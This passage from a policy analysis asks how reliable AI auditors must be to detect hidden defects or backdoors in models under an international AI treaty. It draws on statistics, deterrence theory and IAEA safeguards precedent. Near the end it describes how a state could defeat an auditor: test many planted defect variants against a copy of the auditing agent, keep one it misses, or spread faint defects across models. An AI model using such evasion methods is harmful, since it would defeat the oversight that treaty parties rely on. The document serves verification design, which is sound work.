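Each state also needs its own 59 clean models to check the false-alarm rate against a 5% ceiling, so the full examination grows from 88 models to 176. Good auditors would also fail more often, just as they would if they had to pass the same test twice. Allowing a few misses in each half would help them but would require more models.

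The benefit comes from each state's trust in its own half of the trials, and mixing the sources would not be enough by itself. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that, whatever the sources' reliability, more varied evidence can fail to confirm a claim more strongly, even when other things are equal. This contradicts a long-held view in the philosophy of science. If a state also doubted its own half, for example because the organiser's staff had seen both answer keys, it would have no trusted trials to count.

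### Results that nobody publishes

Honest trials can also mislead a rival who hears only about the successful ones. Suppose the sponsor made 20 independent attempts to score 29 out of 29, using equally good auditors each time, and announced one pass without saying how many attempts it had made. At least one pass was almost certain if the auditors' miss rate was 2%, and 62% likely if it was 10%. The announced pass therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 12 for a pass on a single attempt. A rival who began with even odds should be 62% sure that the auditors are good, instead of 92%.

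A sponsor who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the verdicts gains in a similar way, since an auditor who fails under a naming rule might pass under a flagging rule. Diaconis (1978) found both problems in experiments on extrasensory perception, where investigators had several possible measures of success and subjects sometimes cheated. Diaconis observed that such faults are hard to recognise in the published record, and that the people who uncovered them were often skilled independent observers in the room.

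To prevent selective reporting, the organiser should register every attempt in advance, with its scoring rule and pass mark, and publish every result, including failures. The rival then knows how many attempts were made and can use the right factor to adjust for them. Observers from both states would make it harder to run unregistered attempts. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends similar safeguards for testing the methods that would verify an AI agreement, including pre-agreed threat models, independent replication and, for sensitive work, a panel that both sides trust. None of these measures would reveal a leak, because an examination whose contents have leaked can still follow its registered plan exactly.

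### The objection that priors are arbitrary

Many statisticians distrust subjective priors. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior can be arbitrary or unjustified and can bias the result. The problem is worse between rivals, because each can choose a prior that serves its interests. A state that wanted to reject an auditor could wait for the result, then claim that it had held a Beta(5,5) prior all along or had suspected a leak, and nobody could prove otherwise. A fixed rule, such as requiring 29 successes in 29 trials for 95% confidence, prevents this.

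The fixed rule also depends on these judgements, though less visibly. Somebody had to choose 95% and 10%. The rule also corresponds to a prior, because the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the bound a Bayesian would calculate from Beta(1,0), which leans heavily towards auditors who miss everything. And the rule assumes that the chance of a leak is exactly zero, which for a distrustful state is a much bolder assumption than any choice of *a* and *b*.

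Nuclear negotiators faced the same difficulty. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could describe how often an explosion might be mistaken for an earthquake, but the number of inspections each side proposed was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

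States can make their priors less arbitrary by committing themselves to less. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have an assessor specify only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and then calculate the worst case over every prior consistent with them. For an audit, two states might agree only on a minimum chance that the auditor's miss rate is 2% or lower. The least favourable prior puts exactly that much belief at 2% and the rest just above 10%, so each detection multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.90. To be 95% sure that the miss rate is no higher than 10%, they would need:

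| Agreed minimum chance that the miss rate is 2% or lower | Straight detections needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35 |
| 10% | 61 |
| 1% | 89 |

The states then have to negotiate only one number instead of a distribution. They should agree on it before the trial and write the resulting pass mark into the treaty. This gives them a fixed rule while keeping the judgement behind it visible.

A state may still reject a pass because it suspects a leak. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, revive I. J. Good's technique of running Bayes' rule backwards to find what prior a sceptic's conclusion requires. With a flat prior on an honest auditor's success rate, a state that considers a leak more likely than not after 29 out of 29 must have put the chance of a leak above 1 in 31, or 3.2%, beforehand. The two sides can argue about that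 figure using evidence such as how many people had the answer key and whether earlier examinations had leaked.

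## The reliability a treaty would need

Most of the calculations so far have used a target miss rate below 10%, a figure picked for illustration. The rate a treaty needs depends on the purpose of detection. If the purpose is to deter cheating, the states can derive the required rate from what a cheater stands to gain and lose. The payoffs and probabilities in the worked examples below are hypothetical.

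### When cheating does not pay

Suppose that a state gains G if it hides a defective model and nobody finds it, loses L if inspectors catch it, and gets zero if it complies. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative when *p* is greater than G/(G + L), so above that threshold the state does better by complying. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues use the same expression for a state considering a secret nuclear programme.

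| Gain from undetected cheating | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| One-ninth of the loss | 10% |
| Half the loss | 33% |
| Equal to the loss | 50% |
| Three times the loss | 75% |
| Nine times the loss | 90% |

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates the probability of detection needed to deter cheating when two countries agree to pause frontier AI development. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. Undetected cheating therefore gains a country 0.7, while getting caught restarts the race and loses it 1.5. Cheating leaves a country worse off on average if the probability of detection is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

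Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and notes that a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time at the threshold. A state that fears the other side will miscalculate may want a much higher chance of detection than deterrence requires, but it may be unable to get that by agreement. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, neither country would pay for more than about a 49% chance of catching an advance in time at the start of the pause, because each would rather race than pay for more.

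### Unknown payoffs and late responses

The threshold assumes that the state knows G, L and *p*, cares only about the average outcome, and decides once. A rival can seldom check any of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites for signs that material is being diverted to weapons, expects better detection to deter more, but its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". If a rival knows only that the gain is between a third of the loss and three times the loss, the threshold could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and a cautious rival would have to plan for 75%.

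Detection can also come too late. Suppose that a state caught late keeps a share *k* of its gain. The threshold rises to

G / (L + (1 − k) × G)

If the gain and the loss are equal, a state that keeps half its gain when caught must face a 67% chance of detection to be deterred, instead of 50%. If it keeps all of the gain, only certain detection removes the advantage of cheating. Daley cautions that a regime provides information but no warning if it discovers a prohibited training run after the state has trained and copied the model.

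The time available for detection may also shrink. In Gan's example, a country that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the agreement, but only 5.7 months after two years, because its computing capacity keeps growing. Monitoring that had a 32% chance of detecting the attempt in time at the start would have about a 17% chance after two years.

### The auditor is one factor of three

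An auditor's skill matters only if inspectors examine the defective model and somebody responds to the finding:

overall detection = chance of inspection × auditor's detection rate × chance of a response

The threshold applies to this product, since a violation that nobody answers pays as well as one that nobody finds. If the first and last factors are both 90%, a perfect auditor gives 81%. The auditor's permitted miss rate then depends steeply on the requirement:

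| Overall detection required | Highest miss rate the auditor can have |
|---|---|
| 50% | 38% |
| 75% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | No auditor is good enough |

For declared models, the chance of inspecting a defective one depends on the sample size. If *D* of *N* items are defective, the IAEA's approximate formula requires a sample of N × (1 − 0.1^(1/D)) for a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If a state declares 100 models, inspectors must examine 21 when ten are defective and 90 when only one is.

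A state could also train the model somewhere inspectors never go. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that, if a state conceals its facilities, nobody can rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that a rational cheater will exploit whichever part of a verification regime is least likely to catch it, so the regime's detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part. If detecting hidden sites is the weakest part, a better auditor would raise that probability very little.

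The last factor depends on whether responding is worthwhile. In Gan's example, a country that resumes development after catching the other cheating gets a payoff of 1.0, and one that keeps waiting gets 0.6, so the threat to resume is believable. If racing reduced payoffs more, the country might prefer to wait, and the finding would not change what it does. A country is also more likely to hesitate when the finding is ambiguous. Baker and colleagues list escalating steps a state could take before imposing full penalties, including asking for clarification, conducting focused investigations and more intrusive checks, and demanding a temporary shutdown of computing clusters.

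### What a clean report means

Suppose an auditor with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate examines 1,000 models, 100 of which are defective. The auditor finds 90 of the defective models and misses ten. Of the 900 clean models, it clears 855 and wrongly flags 45. It therefore clears 865 models in total, of which ten, or about 1.2%, are defective.

With a miss rate of 45%, the ceiling after five detections out of five, the auditor would clear 900 models, 45 of them defective. That is 5%, so a clean report would only halve the rival's initial suspicion of 10%. The starting suspicion matters as much as the auditor:

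| Chance of a defect before the audit | After a clean report, 10% miss rate | After a clean report, 45% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 5% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 32% |

A rival that starts with a 50% estimate of the chance of a violation would still put it at nearly 10% after a clean report from the better auditor.

These figures describe one model, but a treaty obliges a state to keep all its models free of prohibited defects. Suppose the better auditor clears 50 of a state's models, each of which had an independent 10% chance of a defect before the audit. Each cleared model still has a 1.16% chance of being defective, so the chance that at least one is defective is 1 − (1 − 0.0116)⁵⁰, or 44%. Independence is more plausible for accidental flaws than for deliberate ones, which a government would plan together.

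### False accusations

The same auditor flags 135 of the 1,000 models, and a third of those are clean. Even a state with no defective models would face regular accusations. If inspectors audit 50 clean models a year, the numbers are:

| False-alarm rate | Expected false accusations a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |

A 5% ceiling on the false-alarm rate therefore looks far too high for a treaty under which every alarm becomes a public accusation. But showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% requires testing nearly 3,000 clean models.

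An easier remedy is to confirm alarms before announcing them. If a second auditor with the same rates re-examines every flagged model, and the two make independent errors, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25% and the yearly chance of a false accusation to 12%. However, the detection rate also falls, from 90% to 81%, because both auditors must find the defect. Both false-alarm figures would fall less if auditors tend to flag the same clean models, as they did in the TrojAI contests.

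False alarms weaken deterrence too. Listner and colleagues include the cost of a false alarm to a compliant state. If that cost is F and the chance of an alarm is α, the threshold becomes

(G + α × F) / (G + L)

If a state would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose by getting caught, and a false alarm does it half as much harm as getting caught, then a 92% chance of a false alarm raises the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 50% to 73%. This overstates the rise, because a cheating state would also face false alarms on its sound models. Still, a state that expects to be accused whatever it does has less reason to comply.

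### The nuclear precedent

The IAEA has had numerical detection goals for almost half a century. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts their origin. The document that sets out states' safeguards obligations called for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but did not define the terms. An advisory group of technical experts spent several years on the problem and decided that four parameters needed numbers, namely the amount of material, the time to detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 the group sent the agency its estimates, which it described as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. The agency accepted them on that basis.

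The 2022 glossary gives these figures:

| Goal | Usual value |
|---|---|
| Detection probability, low verification level | 20% |
| Detection probability, medium level | 50% |
| Detection probability, high level | 90% |
| False-alarm probability | Small, for example 1% |

Inspectors use the verification level to decide how many items to check. The IAEA cautions that actual detection can be lower, because a measurement may miss a defective item.

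The goals also depend on an agreed amount of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Cochran considers the IAEA's amounts far too large and cites an earlier proposal to cut the amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold. AI auditing has no comparable unit. An auditor who finds 90% of blatant defects and 20% of faint ones has no single detection rate until the states agree how strong a defect must be to count.

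Cochran mainly objects to the timing of detection. The agency estimated that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but aimed to detect the diversion of such material within a month. Cochran argues that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the state. A 90% chance of detection would deter little if the state could finish a weapon first.

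Detection is even harder to quantify for secret facilities. Listner and colleagues state that inspectors using every available measure can achieve 90% detection at declared facilities. The simplest of their four ways to estimate detection at undeclared facilities is to assume the same figure, which they admit is almost impossible to validate. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022) reports that the IAEA's presentations suggest targets for undeclared activities would specify how often to carry out certain analyses and visits, rather than a probability. AI inspectors would face the same problem, because a proficiency trial can measure how well an auditor examines a model but not how likely anyone is to find a model that a state never declared.

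### Detection against the cheater's best plan

IAEA analysts assume that a state will cheat in the way least likely to be detected, and they report the detection probability for that method rather than an average over all methods. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues extend the calculation to a state that takes a little material from each of several groups of items.

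One of their examples is a uranium enrichment plant with invented but realistic figures. It holds three groups of cylinders, containing depleted, natural and enriched uranium. A state that took a full significant quantity from one group would do best with natural uranium, where inspectors would catch it 13.2% of the time. It can do better by taking about 20% of the quantity from the depleted cylinders, with a 2.6% chance of detection, and 80% from the enriched ones, with an 8.8% chance:

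1 − (1 − 0.026) × (1 − 0.088) ≈ 11.2%

The state's best plan takes no natural uranium, although that group looks weakest by itself. In a second example, with four groups of plutonium items, inspectors would detect a diversion from any one group at least 90.8% of the time, but only 84.6% of the time if the state diverted from more than one group. An inspectorate with a 90% target would therefore miss it for the plant as a whole, even though it met the target for each group.

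An AI treaty needs the same kind of calculation. A state might choose the type of defect the auditor is worst at detecting. It might also spread a violation across several models, giving each a defect too faint for the auditor to notice. Trials with one conspicuous defect per model would not measure how well the auditor detects this second strategy.

### Targets in proposals for AI agreements

No AI treaty yet sets a reliability requirement. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, their leaders agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

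Researchers' proposals are much more detailed, but none of the leading ones from 2025 and 2026 appears to state a numerical target for detecting violations. They describe the standard in words or rank the available methods:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have AI chips switched off wherever verification cannot give "sufficient assurance" that nobody is misusing them.
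- *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance, the highest of which offers "treaty-grade" confirmation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the framework's own creators consider the highest levels not yet feasible.
- *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms in order of priority, based on an informal assessment of costs and benefits.
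- Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose an inspectorate with continuous monitoring, site visits, and challenge inspections that unusual computing activity would trigger automatically.
- Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative technology.

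*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of verification. The START I nuclear treaty scores highest, at 58.69. The score reflects features such as the number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access, so it cannot be converted into a chance of catching a cheater. Gan's 32% is the closest figure to a target, but it covers the whole regime, not just the auditor, and changes with the payoffs.

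The lack of a number makes it hard for an accreditation body to set a pass mark, because "sufficient assurance" could mean five out of five or 299 out of 299. It also makes an agreement easier to obstruct. Daley warns that opponents can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. A target agreed in advance would make that tactic harder, since opponents would have to show that a particular way of cheating pushed detection below the target.

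### Could modest detection be enough?

A treaty could reasonably accept a mediocre auditor. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a plan for checking satellites for nuclear warheads, relies on random samples and stresses that both the inspectors' confidence in compliance and a potential violator's risk of discovery matter. Audits can also be repeated, and other evidence may expose what the auditor misses. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and devices that record the traffic between chips.

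Repeated audits, like repeated runs of an AI agent, don't help if the auditor misses the same defects every time. The IAEA notes that repeating a nuclear measurement likewise reduces random error but not systematic error. For an auditor who detects 30% of defects in a single audit, further audits would have these effects:

| Audits of the same model | All misses due to chance | 40% of defects always invisible | Same 70% missed every time |
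|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% | 30% |

In the middle column, the auditor has a 50% chance of finding each visible defect in each audit. Detection cannot exceed 60%, no matter how many audits the auditor does.

A deliberate cheater would push the results towards the last column. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. An audit by an AI agent can cost less than $50, so a state with a copy of the agent could train many versions of a hidden defect, test them cheaply, and keep one that the agent missed in every run. Inspectors could reduce this risk by keeping their methods secret and changing them between audits. Repeated audits also take time, and five annual audits would not help against a violation that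 achieves its aim in eight months.

Other evidence is more promising because it can fail for different reasons. If six independent layers each had only a 20% chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it 74% of the time. However, most of the technical layers establish which model a state trained and how it used its chips. They can confirm that the auditor has the right model, but not that the model has no hidden loyalty. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could directly reveal a deliberately planted defect. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear, and none would help find a flaw that the developers had not noticed.

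A modest chance of detection may therefore be enough to deter a state that has little to gain from cheating, or one that fears informers, but it is a poor basis for trusting a state that can study the auditor and has much to gain.

### Pass marks against requirements

Each pass mark in the table below allows no misses. The second column gives the miss rates that a pass rules out with 95% confidence. The third is the detection rate of an auditor exactly at that limit, multiplied by 0.81 to account for a 90% chance of inspection and a 90% chance of a response. The fourth is the chance that a model cleared by this auditor is defective, if the model had a 10% chance of being defective before the audit and the auditor has a 5% false-alarm rate. The requirements are Gan's 32% and the thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, which apply when the gain is one, three and nine times the loss, respectively.

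| Pass mark | Miss rates excluded | Overall detection | Cleared models that are defective | Requirements met | Requirements failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Above 63% | 30% | 6.9% | None | 32%, 50%, 75%, 90% |
| 5 of 5 | Above 45% | 44% | 5.0% | 32% | 50%, 75%, 90% |
| 29 of 29 | Above 9.8% | 73% | 1.1% | 32%, 50% | 75%, 90% |
| 59 of 59 | Above 5.0% | 77% | 0.6% | 32%, 50%, 75% | 90% |

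A pass mark is too low if passing does not establish that the auditor meets the requirement, although the auditor may be much better than the limit. The figures also depend on the trials being independent, the answers being secret, and the planted defects being as hard to find as those a cheater would choose.

Adding more trials soon stops helping. An overall requirement of 75% takes 39 flawless trials, but 80% takes 242, because the auditor must make up for weaknesses in inspection and response. If the states raised each of those two factors from 90% to 95%, the 80% requirement would take only 25 flawless trials. The 90% requirement would become possible, but would take about 1,080.
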